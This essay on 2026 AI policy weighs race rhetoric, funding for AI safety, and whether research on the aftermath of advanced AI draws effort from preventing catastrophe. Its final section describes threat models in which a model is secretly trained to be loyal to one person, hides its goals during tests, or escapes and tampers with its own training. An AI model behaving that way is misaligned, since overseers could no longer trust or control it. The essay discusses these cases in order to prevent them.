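In the second half of 2026, some of the most powerful people in American AI policy were still talking about winning. On 10 August, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg published an essay on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues report that in September President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that America was leading China and would stay ahead. His administration has also argued against regulating AI on the grounds that America might fall behind.

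It is less clear that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues don't see the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they say China isn't obviously trying, at least in public, to get there first. They cite the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence was created and promoted almost entirely by people and organisations linked to the United States. America has also been inconsistent, repeatedly loosening its limits on selling advanced chips abroad, including to China. But China might start racing if it came to believe that America already was. This is probably the best real-world example of how talk about winners could do harm, although nobody can yet show that such talk has changed China's plans.

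On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no provisions on how fast companies may develop AI.

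In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) argues that an agreement like this won't slow the race. His model follows three companies from the automated coder to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Each wants to win a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any one of them would wipe out what all three stand to gain. The table shows how the companies behave in different situations. The 18 months and 75% chance of catastrophe in the first row are assumptions he took from the AI Futures Project.

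| Situation | Share of computing power used to improve AI | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race for a large prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize is a smaller part of what they stand to gain (a quarter instead of half) | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Speed has no effect on who gets the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| All companies follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

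A racing company keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the danger it adds. It will therefore accept another month's delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard, the total danger over the whole period, by at least 0.083. Companies following a common rule would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025, about 33 times smaller.

If one company alone slowed to the pace set by the common rule, its rivals would cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, compared with 6% if all three slowed together. In the model, companies would also slow to the common pace if they published every discovery immediately, because none could get ahead. Gan accepts that real companies would keep some research private and that foreign rivals would read what they published.

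The numbers depend heavily on his assumptions. He chose how fast the companies race and then worked out how strongly the prize must reward speed to produce that pace, so the model doesn't measure how hard real companies are racing. If the race carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule would lower it to about 4%, a much smaller reduction. Each company in the model also keeps one pace throughout, so none can respond to a frightening accident halfway through.

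Audits could still make AI safer. In Gan's model, if every company raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the companies would respond by racing faster. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4%. The accord's drafters say it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Gan points out that this would make the audits compulsory, but each company could still choose its own speed and would have as much to gain from arriving first as before.

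## Whether attention to the aftermath is taken from prevention

Even if aftermath research doesn't speed up any race, it could weaken prevention by using hours and money that prevention needs. People usually assert or deny this from intuition, though there is some evidence about it.

Years earlier, critics of AI companies had similarly complained that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks that complaint into steps and considers whether each supposed effect is real, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it drew effort away from present harms. For example, investment in AI and talk of extinction rose together, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made more people afraid.

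The complaint that aftermath research takes attention from prevention should be checked in the same way. Talk of galaxies and a "permanent underclass" may have spread because AI companies were becoming more valuable, and many of the people talking might never have worked on prevention. People who put prevention first rejected this kind of argument when others used it against them, so they should want good evidence before using it.

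### How much money and how many people

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, estimates how much the main charitable funders give to AI safety.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
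| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million |

The columns add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These rough totals count some money twice, because funders also give through one another. Coefficient's billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and the OpenAI Foundation hasn't published a list of its AI safety grants. The totals also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

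By comparison, Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a 2026 budget of $4.1 million, or $5.1 million if Forethought could expand. Even the larger figure is less than 0.3% of what the funders expect to give, and it would still be under 0.6% if they gave only half that.

The staff numbers are also lopsided. By a rough count, AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, campaigning and similar work. The true number is probably higher, because the count leaves out many academics and some Chinese groups. Forethought, which the count included as a safety organisation, planned for 13 to 16 staff in 2026, a little over 1% of that total. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a career guide, says that a few dozen people are trying to stop AI from concentrating power, and that even fewer do so full-time. If "a few dozen"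 means 40, that is under 4% of the total.

Questions about power appear to be taking a much larger share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, started the fund's grant rounds, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz joined him in 2026. The fund created separate tracks for freedom and fairness in 2024 because it considers both values crucial to humanity's survival and flourishing, according to its *S-Process Tracks* (2026). It expected the Freedom Track to recommend between $2 million and $4 million in the main 2026 round, but the track recommended $31 million. Together, the two tracks accounted for 62% of the round.

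But each track is a panel of evaluators that can support any eligible project, including alignment research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Mowshowitz as an evaluator for the Freedom Track and Soares for the Main Track, and both worry a great deal about extinction. Manifund notes that most of the fund's grants go towards reducing existential risk from AI. So we can't infer from the 62% how much money went to aftermath research.

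### What would move if the research stopped?

The total amount of money for AI safety isn't fixed, and will roughly triple in a year if funders give what they expect to. However, an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) observed that the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had long been in the field, and that few new donors had appeared. Someone who already gives to AI safety may well choose between Forethought and an alignment group.

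Some funders have to choose between work on prevention and work on the aftermath. The Transformative AI Fund, for example, supports both technical safety and research on governing the world after human-level AI, but it expects to give only about $4 million in 2026, so a grant for one leaves less money for the other.

The best evidence for the prevention-first side is that good projects go unfunded. When the new funder grantmaking.ai gave away $1 million in 2026, its reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but only 33 projects received money, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Funding 58 projects at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost around $1.8 million, less than half of Forethought's smaller budget. Some of the unfunded projects may have found money elsewhere, and some may not have been about prevention.

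Whether Forethought's money would otherwise go to such projects depends on who gives it. *Forethought has room for more funding* says that Forethought mostly seeks money from private donors who closely share its outlook, because its work is unusual. Some might have little interest in prevention. But Coefficient and Longview also recommend Forethought to donors they advise, and those donors would probably hear about an alignment group next.

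Moving people into prevention work is harder than moving money. Some of Forethought's researchers advise AI companies on how their models should behave, and they could probably take another safety job fairly easily. But an expert on space law or an economist who studies capital taxes would need much longer to become useful at alignment, and might prefer to return to a university.

Stopping aftermath research would also end whatever it already does for prevention. Suppose that a share d of the researchers would move to prevention, where they would be as useful as everyone else, and that a share o of their present work already helps with prevention. With N researchers, prevention gains

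N × (d − o)

If Forethought had 16 researchers and closed, the effect on prevention would depend on what share of them moved to prevention work and what share of their current work already helped it. If 30% moved and 40% of their work already helped, prevention would lose the equivalent of 1.6 people. If 60% moved and only 20% of their work already helped, prevention would gain the equivalent of 6.4 people, about 0.6% of the present total. Nobody has measured either share, but the gain can't be large while there are so few researchers. It could matter more than a 0.6% increase normally would if they were exceptionally good at alignment.

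The public debate probably uses more time than the research does. If 10,000 people each spent half an hour reading about who will own the galaxies, that would be 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one person's working time. Most of those readers would otherwise have read something else. The time of a few writers matters most. Mowshowitz, for example, has a large audience for his writing about safety and spent part of January on inequality.

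### Does one worry push out another?

People might be able to worry about only a few AI risks at once, regardless of budgets. Nobody seems to have tested whether hearing about the aftermath makes people care less about prevention. The closest experiments on AI tested an older complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third were American, and those in the second were split evenly between Britain and the United States. One group read five news headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present dangers such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten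 real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing similar across the three topics.

Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be. Reading about extinction raised their ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. It didn't consistently lower their concern about present harms. The table shows how the reading changed ratings of present harms compared with the control group.

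| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How serious they would be (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The researchers tested dozens of hypotheses, so some differences would have appeared by chance. After they corrected for this, only the 0.18 rise was clearly significant. The fall of 0.42, the paper's best evidence for distraction, came very close. But the larger third experiment used the same scale and found a small, insignificant rise. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one looks unlikely, at least in the minutes after someone reads a few headlines.

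People can give two dangers high scores without giving anything up, but a legislature may have time for only one bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point. The result is evidence against the simple theory that concern about one danger distracts individuals from another, but it doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

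A survey that makes people choose has a different problem, because adding one risk to their choices means dropping another, even if they remain just as worried about the one they drop. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked 272 experts which three of 24 AI risks worried them most over the five years to 2030. Centralisation of power was among the top three for 23.5% of them, and dangerous capabilities for 21.6%. Concern about power is clearly common among experts, but these figures can't show whether it reduces their concern about other risks.

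Psychologists have studied whether worry about one risk reduces worry about others, an idea they call the "finite pool of worry". Elke Weber, who helped to develop it, cited Argentine farmers who became less worried about politics as they grew more worried about the climate, although the political risks hadn't changed. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (Sisco and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on a larger scale during the pandemic. It found that greater worry about Covid-19 didn't make people less worried about climate change, but that the public paid less attention to climate change while the pandemic dominated the news. If AI works the same way, a month of debate about the survivors could draw attention away from extinction without making people less afraid of it.

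Climate research also offers a closer parallel. In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, Carrico and colleagues (2015) found no evidence for some people's fear that discussing how to live with a warmer world would weaken support for cutting emissions.

Studies of geoengineering, which would use technology to cool the planet or remove carbon dioxide from the air, have found more mixed results. *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz, 2016) describes an experiment in which more than 650 Germans could pay for cuts in emissions. Those who had learned about cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere paid for more cuts than the others, perhaps because the idea alarmed them. But *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* (Raimi and colleagues,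 2019) found that Americans who read about geoengineering as a major solution worried less about climate change and supported emission cuts less. Describing it as a partial solution was less likely to have this effect.

This suggests that how people write about the aftermath matters. An essay only about who will be richest in a future where everyone is rich could reassure readers, much as a major solution does, but one that opens with the warning that most people may die might not. However, a tax on galaxies offers no protection from a misaligned AI, whereas adaptation and geoengineering offer some protection from climate change, so readers have less reason to treat the tax as a substitute for prevention.

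A direct test would randomly assign people to read an article about who will own the future, an article about AI killing everyone, both, or neither. Researchers would then ask them to divide real money between causes, once right away and again a month later. The test would be most useful with donors, officials and students choosing careers, because their decisions determine how much prevention gets done.

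### Planning for survivors in the Cold War

Governments have planned for the survivors of a catastrophe while also trying to prevent it. In 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress for just over $200 million, about 0.4% of US defence spending, to find, stock and build fallout shelters, and Congress approved it. Opponents of civil defence said that drills and shelters made nuclear war seem survivable and therefore more acceptable.

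Kennedy called shelters "insurance we trust will never be needed". A war could begin by accident or by enemy attack, and the number of people with shelter would then matter. The strategist Herman Kahn made the argument more bluntly in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He estimated that the American economy might recover within a year if two million people died, but might need a century if 160 million did. He thought refusing to distinguish between those outcomes was foolish.

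Kahn also thought that protecting the population would help America stand up to the Soviet Union by making American threats easier to believe. This concedes part of the opponents' argument, that a government with good shelters might take risks in a crisis that it would otherwise avoid, though Kahn saw an advantage in that.

Some evidence suggests that leaders considered civil defence when deciding whether to attack. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy asked his civil defence chief what could be done to protect Americans living within range of the missiles if he decided to invade Cuba. The chief replied that very little could be done in time. This exchange makes the opponents' theory plausible, but it doesn't show that better shelters would have led Kennedy to invade.

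Officials could be too optimistic about surviving a nuclear war. In the early 1980s T. K. Jones, a senior Pentagon official, told the journalist Robert Scheer that most Americans could survive one if they had enough shovels to dig shelters. The remark became notorious and helped critics portray the Reagan administration as reckless.

In Britain, advice on surviving nuclear war seems to have helped the people who wanted to prevent it. In 1980 the government published *Protect and Survive*, a booklet that told families how to build a refuge at home from doors and bags of earth. The historian E. P. Thompson answered with a pamphlet called *Protest and Survive*. Membership of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament grew from a few thousand in 1979 to around 100,000 by the middle of the decade. The booklet was one reason, because it made the war easier to imagine, and many people who imagined it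 joined a protest. Another was NATO's decision to station American cruise missiles in Britain.

Switzerland built shelters for nearly its whole population and never acquired nuclear weapons, so governments that plan for survivors aren't always eager for war. It is hard to learn much more from history. No nuclear war occurred either when governments took shelters seriously or when they neglected them, and shelter programmes often grew because leaders already feared an attack.

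The comparison with civil defence fits some research on the aftermath better than the rest. A bunker that convinced an AI company's chief executive he would survive a disaster might make him more reckless, as Kahn's shelters might have done for a president. A paper on capital taxes wouldn't make him any safer, so it wouldn't encourage recklessness in the same way. But it could give people who had never thought about advanced AI a reason to oppose it, as *Protect and Survive* did with nuclear weapons.

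### Could talk of losers win allies?

One commenter in the January debate compared the prevention-first position to stopping an argument over which monkey gets the banana, because the banana is poisoned. The commenter understood the tactic but doubted that it was wise. The commenter thought a call to ban advanced AI because "the rich will take all the stuff" would spread much better than one based on something out of *The Terminator*. The commenter wanted campaigners to use the argument about the rich because it was true, and rejected bad arguments such as exaggerated claims about data centres' water use.

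The survey experiments offer a little support for this. Hoes and Gilardi found that people rated present dangers as more likely than existential ones, and job losses were among the dangers that concerned them most. A campaign that starts with work and money would therefore start with a danger that more people already believe in. But the researchers didn't test whether that belief makes anyone support a ban.

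In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares rejects a related strategy favored by some people who fear superintelligence, which is to hide that fear and talk about job losses, terrorism or water instead. He says this is dishonest and that listeners tend to notice, because an argument sounds slightly wrong when the speaker thinks the problem is secondary. He also says he has seen the strategy backfire.

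Soares also thinks it is unnecessary to start with familiar problems. At one dinner, people concerned about AI brought up terrorists, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about AI improving itself until it wiped everyone out, perhaps within three years. Soares adds that there may not be time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to extinction, and that solving the familiar problems wouldn't stop superintelligence anyway. But he accepts that the issues overlap and that pointing this out can win support.

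His charge of dishonesty doesn't apply to the commenter, who really believes that a few people might take nearly everything. Someone who also fears extinction can honestly warn about both. His anecdotes aren't strong evidence about the general public, since politicians who have dinner with people worried about AI are probably more open to his message than most. He also says he has no expertise in politics. He complains that years of talk about terrorism achieved nothing that would prevent superintelligence, but frank talk about extinction hasn't stopped anyone from building it yet either.

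His point about solutions is much stronger. People who oppose AI because it will make the rich richer may change their minds if they are offered a share. Suppose that a campaign to halt AI has 100 supporters, of whom 60 fear poverty and 40 fear extinction. The AI companies then promise every adult a regular payment, and half of the 60 leave. The campaign still has 70 supporters, 30 more than it would have had if it had warned only about extinction. But the supporters who fear poverty help prevention only while they also want a halt. They were a majority before the offer, and they might have voted to drop the halt and demand larger payments.

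Some prevention groups already combine the messages. According to Manifund, the Future of Life Institute's programme for people who make videos and other media about AI said in September 2026 that it would prioritise content on the industry's "race-to-replace", worsening harms from advanced systems, and the risk of losing control. A campaigner could test fairly cheaply whether this works by giving different groups of people the different messages, measuring their support for a halt, and then seeing how many still support it when offered the payment.

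### Work that serves both aims

Nobody has to choose between the two kinds of work if one project can do both. Preventing people from seizing power with AI is the best example. 80,000 Hours points out that some of the conditions that would let a misaligned AI seize power would also let the people controlling an AI do so.

A company executive or foreign spy could carry out such a coup by training a model to be secretly loyal to him while it appeared to work normally for everyone else. If the company then used that model to help build the next one, the model could pass on its loyalty, and governments and armies might eventually rely on systems that would obey him in a crisis. Looking for this loyalty is nearly the same task as looking for a goal that training produced by accident, because in both cases the model behaves well during tests and has a reason to hide something.

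| Work | How it could prevent an AI takeover | How it could prevent a human one |
|---|---|---|
| Checking models for hidden goals | Finds dangerous goals that nobody intended | Finds loyalties that somebody planted |
| Better security inside AI companies | Makes it harder for a model to escape or tamper with its own training | Makes it harder for insiders or spies to alter a model secretly |
| Limits on who can command military AI | Gives a misaligned system fewer weapons to use | Stops one official from using the systems for a coup |

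Forethought planned to do several of these things in 2026. It wanted to encourage technical research on detecting secret loyalties and help companies include protection against tampering in their security rules. It planned to hand its work on military command structures to better-placed organisations. It also planned to study whether people could make a takeover by misaligned AI less likely by making deals with AI systems. Almost anyone would call that last project prevention, although an aftermath research group is doing it.

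Its plans also included work on how to govern space and whether liberal democracy is enough to produce a nearly ideal future. That work would do much less to keep people alive over the next few years. A donor who cares only about prevention could reasonably ask to pay for the work on secret loyalties and leave the rest to others.

Preventing an AI catastrophe sometimes conflicts with preventing a small group from gaining too much power. If a government merged every AI company into one secret project, the companies would stop racing each other and might have more time for safety. But whoever ran the project could become powerful enough to ignore everyone else. One of the main arguments 80,000 Hours lists against working to prevent concentrated power is that such power might reduce other risks from AI. Breaking up the project would leave more developers, each with a reason to hurry.

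80,000 Hours considers the concentration of power through AI one of the world's most pressing problems. Yet it advises most people to keep the problem in mind without working on it directly, because researchers don't yet know what works and a bad plan could make things worse. For people who are well placed to help, it says working on the problem is probably the best thing they could do.
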